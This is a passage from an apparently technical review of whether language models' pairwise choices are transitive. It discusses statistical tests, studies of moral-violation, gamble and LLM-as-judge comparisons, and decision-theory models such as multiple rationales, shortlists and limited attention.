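The null model uses gaps between Borda counts as a substitute for gaps between hidden scores. Chawla and colleagues justify this with an approximation that holds when the scores are close together relative to how sharply the choice probability curve bends, but it can fail badly when they are not. Suppose 47 of 50 options are equally good, and option c is slightly better and beats each of them in 55 percent of runs. Options a and b beat all of these practically every time, and a beats b in 95 percent of runs. A Bradley–Terry model fits this record exactly. Yet the gap in Borda counts is smaller between a and b (about 0.018) than between c and the 47 options it narrowly beats (about 0.049). If the probability of winning never falls as the Borda gap grows, c must beat those options at least as often as a beats b. The null model therefore cannot reproduce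 these choices, even though they came from a single-score model.

Nearly certain choices imply widely spread scores, and comparisons of city sizes may well produce such choices. A poor fit to these scores could make the simulated deficits too small, which would cause false rejections, or too large, which would hide real violations. Running the procedure on artificial records from single-score models with widely spread scores would show how often it rejects a true null model.

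Even a perfectly calibrated test would not rule out all single orderings. The paper's introduction claims that no single utility, "however noisy", can explain the contradictions, but the test covers only noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every option. Suppose options x, y and z have scores of 2, 1 and 0, with independent, normally distributed noise whose standard deviation is 3 for x and 0.5 for y and z. Then p(x,y) = 0.63, p(y,z) = 0.92 and p(x,z) = 0.74. The strong form fails because 0.74 is less than 0.92, even though fixed scores rank the options x, y, z.

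Unequal noise is plausible for language models. A model may have precise information about most cities but vague or conflicting information about a few. If Denver is one of those few, violations should cluster around it. Noise can also be correlated, for instance if two similar jokes gain or lose appeal together. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate correlated noise from multiple orderings.

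The weak form would help separate these explanations. A mixture of three or more orderings can produce a cycle in the true majority choices, but independent, symmetric noise around fixed scores cannot, even if some options are much noisier than others. The researchers say they also computed the excess for the weak form, but their table for fixed prompts and orders has no column for it. The evidence that remains after their controls therefore counts against equal, independent noise around one set of scores, but a single majority ranking is still possible in many of the 27 cases.

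### Seven moral principles in sixty choice sets

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied the weak form and a full test for mixtures of orderings to five widely used models. The options were violations of seven principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. These principles come from moral foundations theory, a psychological account of what people moralise about. Each question described two violations, one sentence per violation, and asked which was morally worse. For example, a question might pair a boy who lays traps to kill stray cats with a US ambassador who jokes in Great Britain about the stupidity of Americans.

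Seven principles form 21 pairs. The researchers took all 42 violations from an earlier study in which people had rated how wrong each one was. They sorted the violations into six blocks, from most to least severe. They asked every question in both presentation orders and kept the results for each order separate, so each model produced 12 choice sets of 21 probabilities. They read the probabilities from the first token, with reasoning switched off.

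Each choice set went through three tests.

- The weak test asks whether one ordering agrees with every majority choice.
- The high-certainty test asks whether one ordering agrees with every choice at least 90 percent of the time.
- The mixture test asks whether any distribution over orderings reproduces all 21 probabilities. Triangle conditions are not sufficient for seven options, so the researchers listed all 5,040 orderings and had a computer search for weights on them that give the observed probabilities.

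| Model | Weak test (of 12) | High-certainty test (of 12) | Mixture test (of 12) | Same result in both orders (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *Total* | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 4 of 30 |

The models' majority choices among seven options followed an ordering 60 percent of the time. Random picks would do so 0.24 percent of the time, since only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 possible patterns follow an ordering. These weak results therefore show more structure than Wasson and colleagues suggest when they call it partial and unstable.

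The mixture test is much harder to pass, and some failures mean little. At least three choice sets passed the high-certainty test but failed the mixture test. For example, if p(x,y) = p(y,z) = 0.99 and p(x,z) = 0.9, every choice follows the ordering x, y, z at least 90 percent of the time. But the triangle sum is 0.99 + 0.99 + 0.1 = 2.08, which exceeds the limit of 2, so no mixture fits. The closer the probabilities are to certainty, the smaller the irregularity needed to fail the test. The researchers read exact probabilities instead of estimating them from samples, so they had no sampling error to allow for. They allowed for some numerical error, but the paper gives it only as a symbol, without a value. Measuring how far each set lies from the nearest mixture would distinguish a trivial failure from a cycle.

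### Reversing the presentation order

The presentation order had a large effect. Reversing it changed whether the choices passed the weak test in 8 of the 30 comparisons, the result of the mixture test in 5, and the ranking of the principles or the list of violations in 26. Some of these 26 changes were small. In the most severe block, GPT-5.2's two rankings differ only in whether authority or sanctity comes fifth.

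Other changes were drastic. In the same block, Grok ranked the violations, from worst to least bad, as liberty, physical care, fairness, sanctity, emotional care, authority and loyalty. With the order reversed, it ranked them as loyalty, emotional care, authority, sanctity, fairness, physical care and liberty, which is the opposite ranking except that emotional care and authority are swapped. The ambassador's joke was now the worst act, and a man stopping his wife from leaving home was the least bad. This set was the only one of Grok's 12 to pass the high-certainty test, and it also passed the mixture test.

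A strong position effect can produce such results even if the model has no ranking of moral violations. Suppose a fixed list determines which option in each pair appears first, and the model nearly always picks the option shown first. Its choices then follow the order of the list and can pass all three tests. If the tester reverses every pair, the choices follow the list backwards and can pass again. Passing in one presentation order is therefore weak evidence that the content of the options determined the ranking. Getting the same ranking in both orders is much better evidence.

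By that standard, only two of the 30 comparisons gave the same full ranking twice, both for GPT-5.2. The two other stable results are cycles. In the second most severe block, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek each violated the weak form in both orders. All four contradictions involved the same three acts: a staff member loudly interrupts a mayor's speech, a boy tells a woman she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former US general says he would never buy an American product. Position cannot easily explain a contradiction that appears in both orders in two models from different developers, so these are among the study's best candidates for contradictions that come from the content of the options.

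People had rated the physical care violations as more severe than the loyalty violations in every block, so a model that ranks physical care first may be responding to severity rather than the principle. Wasson and colleagues point this out, and note that it doesn't affect the transitivity tests, which check only whether some ordering exists.

### Consistency created by pooling

Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 choice sets, as many studies of moral judgement do. The pooled choices of four of the five models passed both the weak test and the mixture test, while Llama 4 still had majority cycles. Those four models had nearly identical rankings, with physical care first and loyalty last, which resembled the rankings of most people in an earlier experiment. Gemini passed the mixture test after pooling, although none of its 12 sets had passed it separately.

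A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a tester asks about three options in two different settings.

| | p(a,b) | p(b,c) | p(a,c) | Majority choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | a over b, b over c, c over a |
| Setting 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.90 | b over a, c over b, a over c |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | a over b, b over c, a over c |

In each setting, the majority choices form a cycle and the record fails the triangle condition. The average of the two records passes both tests and gives the ranking a, b, c, which describes neither setting. Averaging tends to move probabilities towards one half, where the triangle condition is easy to satisfy because three probabilities between one third and two thirds cannot sum to more than 2.

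Pooling records that each pass the mixture test always gives a pass, because if each record comes from a distribution over orderings, their average comes from the average of those distributions. Pooling can also turn failures of this test into a pass. On the weak test, pooling can turn failures into a pass or passes into a failure. Wasson and colleagues give an example with p(x,y), p(y,z) and p(x,z) equal to 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one record and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in another. The majority choices in each record fit an ordering, but the averages of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45 give majority choices that form a cycle.

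They conclude that the pooled hierarchy is an artefact that matches no individual choice set. In their results, the pooled rankings for DeepSeek, Grok and Gemini do differ from every ranking found in separate sets, but GPT-5.2's pooled ranking is the same one it gave in both presentation orders of the fourth block.

Some pooling is legitimate, such as averaging the two presentation orders of one question to cancel a position effect. But averaging over six sets of violations combines different options under one label, such as a boy who traps cats and a teacher who hits a pupil's hand with a ruler. The pooled test does both, so it does not show how much of the apparent consistency comes from each kind of averaging. The researchers have published all 60 sets of probabilities, and averaging only the two orders within each block would show this.

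### Gambles with Llama models

An earlier study from the same group found far fewer violations. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on choices between gambles, such as a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 and an 8/24 chance of winning $4.75. It used five sets of five gambles from experiments with people, including three from Tversky's 1969 study. Each question appeared in six formats, which differed in how the prize was written and whether the chance was a fraction or a percentage. Each model answered every format in both presentation orders with ten random seeds, for a total of 60,000 choices across all models.

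The researchers compared the weak form and the mixture model with an unrestricted model that allows any choice probabilities. They used Bayes factors, which measure how much better one model predicts the data than another. A factor below 0.316 counted as substantial evidence of a violation. Of the 600 factors, 11 fell below this threshold, ten for the mixture model and one for the weak form. Seven of the 11 came from Llama 3 8B Instruct, and six came from the format with a percentage and a dollar sign. None came from a base model, which has been pretrained but not yet trained as an assistant.

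Song and colleagues suggest that training as an assistant may have caused the violations, which would fit the idea that mixed objectives produce contradictions. But the comparison has another explanation. The researchers combined the choices from both presentation orders before testing them, so a base model that always picked the gamble listed first would appear to choose each gamble exactly half the time. Probabilities of one half satisfy all three conditions, and a mixture that gives every ordering the same weight produces them. Such a model would pass the mixture test without comparing the gambles, while an assistant that makes definite choices has more opportunities to fail.

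The method also tends to favour the mixture model when a record fits both. For five options, only 12 percent of all combinations of probabilities satisfy the weak form, and 5 percent fit a mixture. If all combinations are equally likely in advance, the Bayes factor can reach about 8 for the weak form and 20 for the mixture. The mixture model did better than the weak form for most Llama models and formats, but part of its advantage may come from allowing fewer combinations.

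### Judges of chatbots

Language models also choose between chatbots' replies when developers use them to rank the chatbots. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) examined AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge model compares each chatbot's replies with those of a fixed baseline chatbot. They averaged the judge's preferences over both presentation orders and counted the instructions on which its preferences among three chatbots formed a cycle.

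With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, cycles occurred on 4.0 percent of instructions when the three chatbots clearly differed in quality and on 8.5 percent when they were similar. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles occurred on 20.9 to 22.9 percent of instructions, whether or not the chatbots were similar. Coin tosses would produce a cycle 25 percent of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's comparisons were barely more consistent than chance. Xu and colleagues suspect that it could not tell the replies apart and mostly followed its biases.

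When the researchers averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, the cycles disappeared. No set of three among the 20 chatbots had a majority cycle, although a few did when the researchers assigned positions at random and queried the judge only once. Pooling had the same effect with the moral principles, but here the average is the quantity of interest. A leaderboard is meant to show which chatbot does better across many requests, and it can do so correctly even if the judge contradicts itself on some of them.

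Violations of the strong form remained, and they affect the leaderboard. Suppose chatbot x beats y in 60 percent of comparisons, x beats the baseline in 70 percent, and y beats the baseline in 80 percent. The majority choices rank x first, but a ranking by wins against the baseline puts y ahead. Xu and colleagues found that changing the baseline changed the order of the chatbots. When they instead compared every pair of chatbots and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on replies, rose from 95.0 to 96.4 percent.

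### How the 2026 results can disagree

Chawla and colleagues conclude that language models' choices contain several orderings. Wasson and colleagues find little evidence for mixtures of orderings and conclude that, when choices are consistent, a single ranking usually explains them. Both can be right about their data, partly because they test different conditions. For example, a record with probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.6 fails the strong test, which Chawla and colleagues would count as evidence against a single-score model. The same record passes the weak test and fails the mixture test, which Wasson and colleagues would count as evidence for a single ranking and against several. The record has one majority ranking, but neither a single-score model nor a mixture of orderings can reproduce its probabilities.

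Chawla and colleagues require a mixture to predict held-out choices better than a Bradley–Terry model, which an imperfect mixture can do. Wasson and colleagues require it to reproduce every probability almost exactly. A mixture that is close to the truth could easily meet the first standard and fail the second.

Chawla and colleagues checked for contradictions with the prompt and order held fixed, but they fitted their mixture to choices pooled over four prompts and both orders. If a model applies a different ordering under each prompt, the pooled choices will fit a mixture even if the model never switches orderings within a prompt. Wasson and colleagues tested each set of choices separately and found that most of the apparent mixtures disappeared.

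The models and questions differ too. Wasson and colleagues used commercial and open-weight models with reasoning switched off, and read only one output token. Chawla and colleagues used smaller open-weight models, several of which reasoned before they answered, and sampled complete answers. Liu and colleagues found that reasoning alone can change how consistent a model's choices are. For the moral questions, models in one study decided whom a car should hit, while models in the other decided which of two rude or cruel acts was worse.

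Applying each test to the other data set would remove some of this uncertainty. Checking the triangle condition on the choices among 50 items, within each prompt and averaging both orders, would show whether a mixture is possible there. Measuring the strong-form deficits in the 60 moral choice sets would show whether those AI models' choices also depart from single-score models by several percentage points. Neither check requires asking any model new questions.

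## Explaining contradictory choices by several orderings

If an assistant's answers still contradict each other after a tester has allowed for listing order, wording and random variation, no single ordering will explain them. Decision theorists have proposed models in which the chooser has several rationales (orderings or criteria that each rank some or all of the options) and a rule for combining them. An assistant trained on mixed objectives is an obvious candidate for such a model, since helpfulness and safety, or the views of different groups of raters, could be separate rationales. If the combining rule is loose enough, the model fits every possible record of choices, so a good fit is no evidence about the chooser.

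### A different ordering for each menu

Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, let the chooser apply different orderings to different menus. A set of orderings explains a record of choices if every pick is the best option on its menu according to at least one ordering in the set. They look for the smallest set that works. If one ordering is enough, the choices are rationalisable. The more orderings it takes to explain a record, the less meaningful the explanation is.

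In the running example, the assistant picks a from {a,b}, b from {b,c}, and c from both {a,c} and {a,b,c}. The ordering a, b, c explains the first two picks, and the ordering c, b, a explains the other two. On this account, the assistant follows c, b, a whenever a and c are both available, and a, b, c otherwise.

Three other pairs of orderings also work, each combining c, a, b with an ordering that ranks b above c. The assistant then follows c, a, b whenever a is on the menu, and ranks b above c when a is missing. This resembles an example by Luce and Raiffa, in which a diner picks chicken when the menu has only chicken and steak, but steak when it also has frog's legs, which may indicate a good kitchen. Similarly, if reply a declines the user's request, its presence among the drafts might indicate that the request is sensitive, which would favour a cautious reply c over a more helpful reply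 b.

Each of the four pairs includes one ordering with c at the top and another that ranks b above c. The record does not determine anything else about the pairs.

Two orderings can explain any record on three options, and n − 1 orderings can explain any record on n options. The method starts with a fallback, which is any option that the chooser does not pick from the full menu. Each other option x gets an ordering with x first and the fallback second. If the chooser picks x from some menu, x's ordering explains the pick. If the chooser picks the fallback, the menu can't be the full one, so it lacks some other option x, and the fallback is the best available option in x's ordering. With b as the fallback, the orderings for the running example are a, b, c and c, b, a.

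Without a limit on the number of orderings, then, no record can refute the model. A limit makes it testable, because the share of records that fewer than n − 1 orderings can explain approaches zero as n grows. If two orderings explained an assistant's picks from every menu of ten replies, that would be a real finding. The tester needs menus of three or more, however. Any ordering and its reverse together explain every possible set of pairwise choices, so the 1,225 pairs that Chawla and colleagues collected for each set of items could never refute a two-ordering version of this model. (Their own model also gives each ordering a fixed probability, which does restrict how often each option wins.)

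Alcantud, Cantone and colleagues (2022), in *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots*, object that one set of orderings can explain very different behaviour. The orderings (a, b, c) and (c, a, b) explain the running example, but also seven other records on the same three replies. They propose making the assignment of orderings to menus part of the explanation. Kalai and colleagues likewise acknowledge that the restaurant story is appealing partly because its trigger, the presence of frog's legs, is so simple. A tester who cannot state the trigger cannot use the model to predict which ordering the assistant will apply to a new menu.

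An assistant with mixed objectives could have this kind of trigger. For example, it might pick the most helpful reply on the menu, but switch to the safest reply if the most helpful one has a safety score below 3.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| d | 1 | 5 |
| e | 2 | 3 |
| f | 3 | 1 |

The assistant picks e from {d,e}, e from {e,f} and d from {d,f}. From {d,e,f} it picks d, even though it chose e over each of the others in pairs. The contradiction arises because f, the most helpful reply, fails the safety check, which makes the assistant ignore helpfulness altogether. An assistant that only discarded f and took the most helpful remaining reply would follow a single ordering. The rule here uses two orderings by design, following a procedure that Kalai and colleagues describe, in which a person acts morally until doing so requires too much personal sacrifice and then acts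 selfishly.

The number of orderings is a poor guide to how complicated a procedure is. A diner who always orders the second-cheapest wine follows one simple rule based on one ordering. Kalai and colleagues prove that explaining such choices among n options takes log₂ n orderings, rounded up, so explaining choices from a list of eight wines takes three. Explaining a voter who always picks the median candidate from any odd-sized subset of 100 candidates would take more than 40. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this voter might be better described as trying to balance two opposed rationales in every choice. *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* studies rules that combine several utility functions within each choice. It finds that, under an additional assumption about scale, almost all records need at most five utility functions per "mistake".

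### A shortlist, then a decision

In Manzini and Mariotti's *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* (2007), the chooser applies the same two criteria in the same order to every menu. The chooser first uses a screening criterion to remove each option that is worse, by that criterion, than another on the menu, and then uses a deciding criterion to pick from the remaining shortlist. Neither criterion has to compare every pair of options. If screening always leaves exactly one option, the choices follow a single ordering.

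In the running example, suppose the screening criterion ranks a above b and makes no other comparison, and the deciding criterion ranks the replies b, c, a from best to worst.

| Menu | Shortlist | Pick |
|---|---|---|
| {a,b} | a | a |
| {b,c} | b, c | b |
| {a,c} | a, c | c |
| {a,b,c} | a, c | c |

Reply b is the best by the deciding criterion, but it never reaches the shortlist when a is available.

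An assistant follows this procedure if it screens the replies using the earlier harm threshold of 2, then picks the most helpful one left. If a, b and c have harm scores of 1, 5 and 3 and helpfulness scores of 1, 3 and 2, it gives the four answers in the table. Manzini and Mariotti give the example of an arbitrator who first rejects any allocation if another is better for someone and worse for no one, then picks the fairest of the rest.

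No shortlist can explain choices in which an option wins all its pairs but loses in the larger menu. If reply e beats both d and f in pairs, neither d nor f can remove e by the screening criterion, because the one that did would also have beaten e in their pair. For the same reason, the deciding criterion cannot rank d or f above e if that reply reaches the shortlist. Reply e must therefore be the pick from {d,e,f}. This means no shortlist can explain the choices of the assistant that switches from helpfulness to safety, although it uses the same two kinds of score as the assistant with the harm threshold.

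With three options, the restriction leaves 12 of the 24 possible records, six that follow an ordering and six that contain a cycle. A shortlist can explain all six records with a cycle, because each is the running example with the replies relabelled. In each of the 12 records that the restriction rules out, one option is chosen from both of its pairs but not from the full menu.

Manzini and Mariotti prove that if a fixed sequence of criteria, however long, selects an option over each of the others in pairs, it also selects that option from the menu containing them all. A tester can therefore refute this model without limiting the number of criteria, which is not possible for the model that allows a new ordering for each menu.

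With four or more options, a shortlist must satisfy a second condition. If the chooser picks steak over fish, and also picks steak when the menu adds a large selection of pizzas, then it cannot pick fish when the menu adds only some of those pizzas. Its choice from the larger menu shows that none of the pizzas gives a reason to reject steak. The restrictions tighten quickly as options are added. Half of all records on three options fit a shortlist, but only about 1.2 percent of random choosers do so across all menus of four.

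Shortlists explained few people's contradictory choices in two online experiments. Akgün and Gerasimou (2026), in *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, analysed these experiments, in which knitters chose among four dresses or five ponchos. No single ordering explained the choices of 82 of the 277 people in the dress experiment and 167 of the 336 in the poncho experiment. A shortlist explained the choices of 4 of those 82 and 16 of those 167. This fits Manzini and Mariotti's finding that menu effects accounted for more of people's failures to follow one ordering than cycles did. A shortlist could better explain the choices of an AI system whose contradictions are mainly cycles.

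When a shortlist fits the choices, an observer can learn part of how the criteria rank the options. Akgün and Gerasimou use a relabelled version of the running example and find 12 pairs of criteria that explain it. In all 12, the screening criterion ranks a above b and the deciding criterion ranks b above c. This is because b beats c when only those two are offered, so c can win from the full menu only after b is removed, and only a can remove it. Either criterion could be responsible for c's win over a. If both criteria have to be transitive, only the pair of criteria in the table remains.

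Without that requirement, the explanation can be circular. Manzini and Mariotti give a simple way to construct the criteria, in which the deciding criterion copies the chooser's pairwise picks. In the running example, that criterion ranks a above b, b above c and c above a. It reproduces the choices, but it contains the same cycle that the model was supposed to explain.

### One ordering limited by what others could justify

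The model in *A Model of Justification* (Ridout, 2020) also has two steps, but all its orderings are complete. The chooser has one true ordering and a set of orderings that it considers justifiable. From each menu, it keeps the options that at least one justifiable ordering ranks first, then chooses the one that its true ordering ranks highest.

Ridout illustrates the model with a 1979 experiment in which people chose between two rooms, each showing a film, with a stranger in a wheelchair sitting in one of them. When the films differed, subjects usually chose the empty room, which they could justify by a taste in films. When both rooms showed the same film, they lacked that excuse and usually did not avoid the stranger. Someone who behaves this way can prefer film 1 alone to film 2 alone, film 2 alone to film 1 with the stranger, and film 1 with the stranger to film 1 alone.

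In the running example, the true ordering must be b, c, a, and every justifiable ordering must rank a above b. The justifiable orderings must include both a, b, c and c, a, b. The assistant can justify picking b over c, but not b over a. From the full menu it can justify a or c, and it picks c. The true ordering is the same as the deciding criterion in the transitive shortlist, and the requirement to rank a above b replaces the screening criterion.

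The model also explains the assistant that switches to safety. Helpfulness ranks the replies f, e, d and safety ranks them d, e, f. Reply e is justifiable in each of its pairs because one of the orderings ranks it above the other reply, but neither ranks it first among all three. If the assistant's true ordering is e, d, f, it picks e from both of those pairs and d from the full menu. With three options, the model explains 18 of the 24 possible records. It rules out only the six in which the chooser picks an option from the full menu that it rejects in both of that option's pairs.

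### Votes among rationales

Another possibility is that every rationale counts in every choice. Alcantud and colleagues treat each rationale as a voter. A voter approves of an option unless it prefers another option on the menu, and the chooser accepts every option that more than a fixed share of voters approve of. The chooser may accept several options from a menu, or none.

No set of voters can explain the running example under this rule, whatever the share. A voter who approves of c on the full menu finds nothing there that beats it, so the same voter also approves of c on {b,c}. Since c loses no votes when a is removed, a rule that accepts c from {a,b,c} must also accept it from {b,c}. But the assistant picks only b from {b,c}.

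This is Sen's property alpha, and Alcantud and colleagues prove that it is the only restriction. Any record that satisfies it fits some set of voters for every share, from a single vote to near unanimity. If an assistant always picks exactly one reply and its record covers every menu, property alpha is equivalent to the weak axiom, so a single ordering can explain any record that voting by a fixed share can.

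The model becomes useful when an assistant can decline to choose. If a reply needs more than half the votes to be accepted, an assistant made up of the three equal groups whose majorities form a cycle accepts one reply from each pair but none from the full menu, where each reply gets only a third of the votes. Disagreement could also explain why an assistant declines to choose between two replies that it would accept separately. Alcantud and colleagues recount that the economist Thomas Schelling found two attractive encyclopedias and bought neither, although he would happily have bought either if it had been the only one available. Two voters with opposite rankings would produce the same result, because each encyclopedia gets half the votes when both are available and all the votes when it is the only one.

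Any required share of votes can explain the same records, so the accepted options do not show which share the chooser requires. But the number of voters needed can depend on the share. Suppose a chooser accepts everything from menus of up to three options but rejects one particular option whenever it appears among four or more. With six options in total, a majority rule needs at most five voters to explain these choices, while a rule that accepts any option with at least one vote needs at least ten.

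Choosing the reply that the most voters rank first, even without a majority, does explain the running example. Suppose three voters rank the replies in the order a, b, c; three in the order b, c, a; and four in the order c, a, b. Then a beats b by 7 to 3, b beats c by 6 to 4, c beats a by 7 to 3, and c wins on the full menu with four first places. But this rule can produce all 24 possible records on three options, so its fit to any one record is no evidence for it.

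### When the rationales disagree

A more cautious rule ranks x above y only if all the rationales do, and leaves the pair unranked otherwise. As with Pareto dominance, the resulting preference is incomplete but never forms a cycle.

Unranked options are easy to confuse with equally good ones. Alcantud and colleagues discuss an example by Eliaz and Ok in which a mother rents a film for two children. Alice ranks the films y, z, x and Tom ranks them x, y, z. Both prefer y to z, but they disagree about where x ranks. The mother would accept x or z if only those two were available, and x or y if all three were. If x and z were equally good, adding y could not eliminate z and leave x acceptable. Her choices therefore show that x and z are unranked, but only because she can accept more than one film.

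When a chooser has to pick one option, a tester can use the small-improvement test for ties instead. Suppose reply g scores 5 for helpfulness and 2 for safety, while reply h scores 2 and 5. The two rationales rank the replies in opposite orders, so neither reply ranks above the other. The tester then edits g into g+, which scores 6 and 3. Both rationales rank g+ above g, but they still rank g+ and h in opposite orders, so g+ does not rank above h, as it would if g and h were equally good.

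When choices vary between runs, a single-score model can be tested on the frequencies it predicts. Suppose the assistant picks g over h in half of all runs, and picks g+, the improved version of g, over g in 95 percent. In a single-score model, g and h must then have the same score, so the assistant should also pick g+ over h in 95 percent of runs. If it does so in only 55 percent, the improvement was large enough to notice but barely changed the choice against h, so equal scores cannot explain the even split between g and h.

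The small-improvement test can rule out indifference, but this result would not prove that the preference is incomplete. An assistant that ranks by helpfulness in half its runs and by safety in the other half would also always pick g+ over g and pick each of them over h only half the time, even though it would have a complete ordering in every run.

Choices among unranked options can look contradictory even when every pick is acceptable. If a, b and c are all unranked, each of the four answers in the running example is acceptable, and the cycle is no sign of a mistake. But the same explanation fits every other record of choices. Freer and Martinelli (2021), in *An Algebraic Approach to Revealed Preference*, note that theories that do not assume completeness lose all empirical content if a pick only has to be an option that nothing else beats. They therefore require a pick to be at least as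 good as every other option on the menu. Under that stricter definition, dropping completeness explains no additional choices if preferences still have to be transitive, a result they credit to Chambers and colleagues.

The looser definition becomes testable if the tester includes comparisons on which the rationales must agree. If g+ is better than g by every plausible standard, no incomplete preference of this kind allows an assistant to pick g from a menu containing both. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) describes two ways to model a decision-maker who cannot tell similar options apart. A random utility model adds noise to produce a single pick, while a choice function that allows incompleteness can represent this inability directly. Forcing a single pick hides the difference between the two, so the tester can also let the assistant answer "either" or "neither".

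A series of acceptable choices can still leave an agent worse off. An agent that holds g+ may trade it for h, since neither ranks above the other, and later, for the same reason, trade h for g. It ends up with g, which is worse than g+ by both rationales. To avoid this, the agent would have to remember what it gave up.

### Whether rationales are parts of the chooser

Kalai and colleagues recommend looking for the fewest orderings that explain the choices mainly when an observer knows nothing about the options or the chooser's motives. They agree with Sen that an observer who knows the motives should include them in the description of the options, as with the guest who declines the last apple. On this reading, the smallest set of orderings summarises the choices and need not correspond to anything inside the chooser.

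The running example gives little support for a stronger conclusion, because a shortlist, a set of justifiable orderings, ten voters and four pairs of orderings all reproduce its answers. The single ordering c, a, b with one mistake also reproduces them. Every record on three options is at most one answer away from an ordering, so explaining a record by one ordering and a mistake is as hard to refute as explaining it by two orderings.

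Larger records can rule out more explanations, but many usually remain. For the four people whose dress choices fit a shortlist, Akgün and Gerasimou found an average of 768 pairs of criteria that fit equally well, or 24 if both criteria had to be transitive. But when no single ordering explained a person's choices exactly, usually just one came closest. For 68 percent of these people in the dress experiment and 80 percent in the poncho experiment, the closest ordering fitted better than would be plausible if they had picked at random. One ordering with a few mistakes may therefore be a more useful summary than several rationales that fit perfectly.

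Ridout argues for restricting what can count as a rationale. If the justifiable orderings must be transitive and agree with comparisons that no reasonable person would dispute, fewer orderings qualify, and those that do are easier to interpret. For an AI system, a developer's rating guidelines could supply such restrictions. A shortlist is more credible if its screening criterion matches a written safety threshold than if a program found the criterion by searching through all possible ones.

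A tester can also edit the options to check whether a proposed rationale affects the choices. In the harm-threshold explanation of the running example, b loses to a only because b's harm score is 5. If the tester removes b's harmful passage, lowering its score to 3 without changing its helpfulness, b should win every menu that contains it. An explanation in which a's presence makes the assistant cautious does not predict that. It predicts that c would stay ahead of b on the full menu if the tester replaced a with another refusal.

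If the edit works, the assistant's choices depend on harm in the way the model describes. But this would not show that the network has separate components for screening and deciding, because one set of parameters could produce the same choices without computing a shortlist.

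## Explaining contradictory choices by one ordering and a filter

Contradictory choices can also come from a single ordering. An assistant might rank its draft replies consistently but overlook some of them, be unable to justify the one it ranks highest, or misread the menu. Economists model such cases with a filter that determines which options on the menu the chooser considers. The chooser then takes the highest-ranked of those. If the filter were unrestricted, any record of choices would fit any ordering, since the chooser could always have considered only the option it picked. Each model therefore limits how the filter can change from one menu to another, and that limit affects what a tester can infer about the ordering.

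### Overlooked options

Someone who picks the best result on the first page of a web search may never see a better one on the second page. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) use this example in *Revealed Attention* to introduce choice with limited attention. They write Γ(S) for the options the chooser considers in menu S. Γ is an attention filter if removing an option the chooser ignored leaves the considered options unchanged. In symbols, if x is in S but not in Γ(S), then Γ(S) = Γ(S \ {x}), where S \ {x} is the menu without x. "Attention" has its everyday meaning here and does not refer to the attention mechanism in language models.

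Many shortcuts satisfy this condition, such as considering only the three cheapest suppliers, or only the cheapest, the safest and the most fuel-efficient car. A language model would violate it by reading every option in a list of up to 50 but only the first ten in a longer list, because removing an ignored option from a list of 51 would make it read 40 more. A related model, overwhelming choice, covers this case. It assumes that if the chooser considers an option in a large menu, it also considers that option in any smaller menu that contains it.

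If a chooser may ignore some options, picking x from a menu doesn't show that it ranks x above every other option there. But suppose it picks something else once the tester removes another option, y. Removing an ignored option would have changed nothing, so the chooser must have considered y and ranked x above it.

In the running example, the assistant picks a from {a,b}, b from {b,c}, and c from both {a,c} and {a,b,c}. Removing a from the full menu changes the pick from c to b, so the assistant ranks c above a. Removing b changes nothing, and the answers reveal nothing else. Three orderings fit:

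- c, a, b, if the assistant overlooks c in {b,c}
- b, c, a, if it overlooks b in {a,b} and {a,b,c}
- c, b, a, if it overlooks c in {b,c} and b in {a,b}.

The ordering c, a, b is the one that matched three of the four answers earlier, and limited attention explains the fourth as an oversight. Akgün and Gerasimou count 11 combinations of an ordering and a filter that explain these choices.

With three options, limited attention can explain all 24 possible records. Removing an option from a pair leaves no choice to compare, so every inference comes from removing an option from the full menu. Each inference ranks the option picked from the full menu above another option, so the inferences cannot contradict each other.

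A tester therefore needs at least four options. Suppose the assistant also picks a from {a,c,d} but d from {a,d}. Removing c changed the choice, so the assistant ranks a above c. But the running example implied that it ranks c above a, so limited attention cannot explain both sets of choices. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that choices fit the model exactly when these inferences contain no cycle.

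The test is easy to pass even with four options. *Limited attention and models of choice* (Carpentiere and Petralia, 2025) cites a count in which 324 of 864 patterns fit, treating patterns that differ only in the options' names as the same. A random chooser would therefore pass 37.5 percent of the time, compared with about 1.2 percent for the shortlist model. In the dress and poncho experiments, limited attention explained more people's contradictory choices than shortlists did, but it would also have explained more random ones. Akgün and Gerasimou favour filters that ignore as few options as possible. This criterion often eliminated thousands of perfectly fitting explanations in the dress data and hundreds of thousands in the poncho data, but usually left several.

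When attention is limited, the obvious reading of a choice record can also be backwards. Masatlioglu and colleagues describe a supermarket whose first aisle holds two products, and a customer who never visits the second aisle. The customer ranks four products, from best to worst, as t, x, z, y. The shop puts y and z in the first aisle whenever it has them, and x is too bulky to share an aisle with y, so the customer never buys x when y is in stock. With all four in stock, the customer buys z. If y sells out, x takes its place and the customer buys x. If z then sells out, t takes its place and the customer buys t. The first change reveals that the customer ranks z above y, and the second that they rank x above z. They therefore rank x above y, even though they never choose x when y is available. An AI agent that sees only the top results from a search tool could produce the same kind of record.

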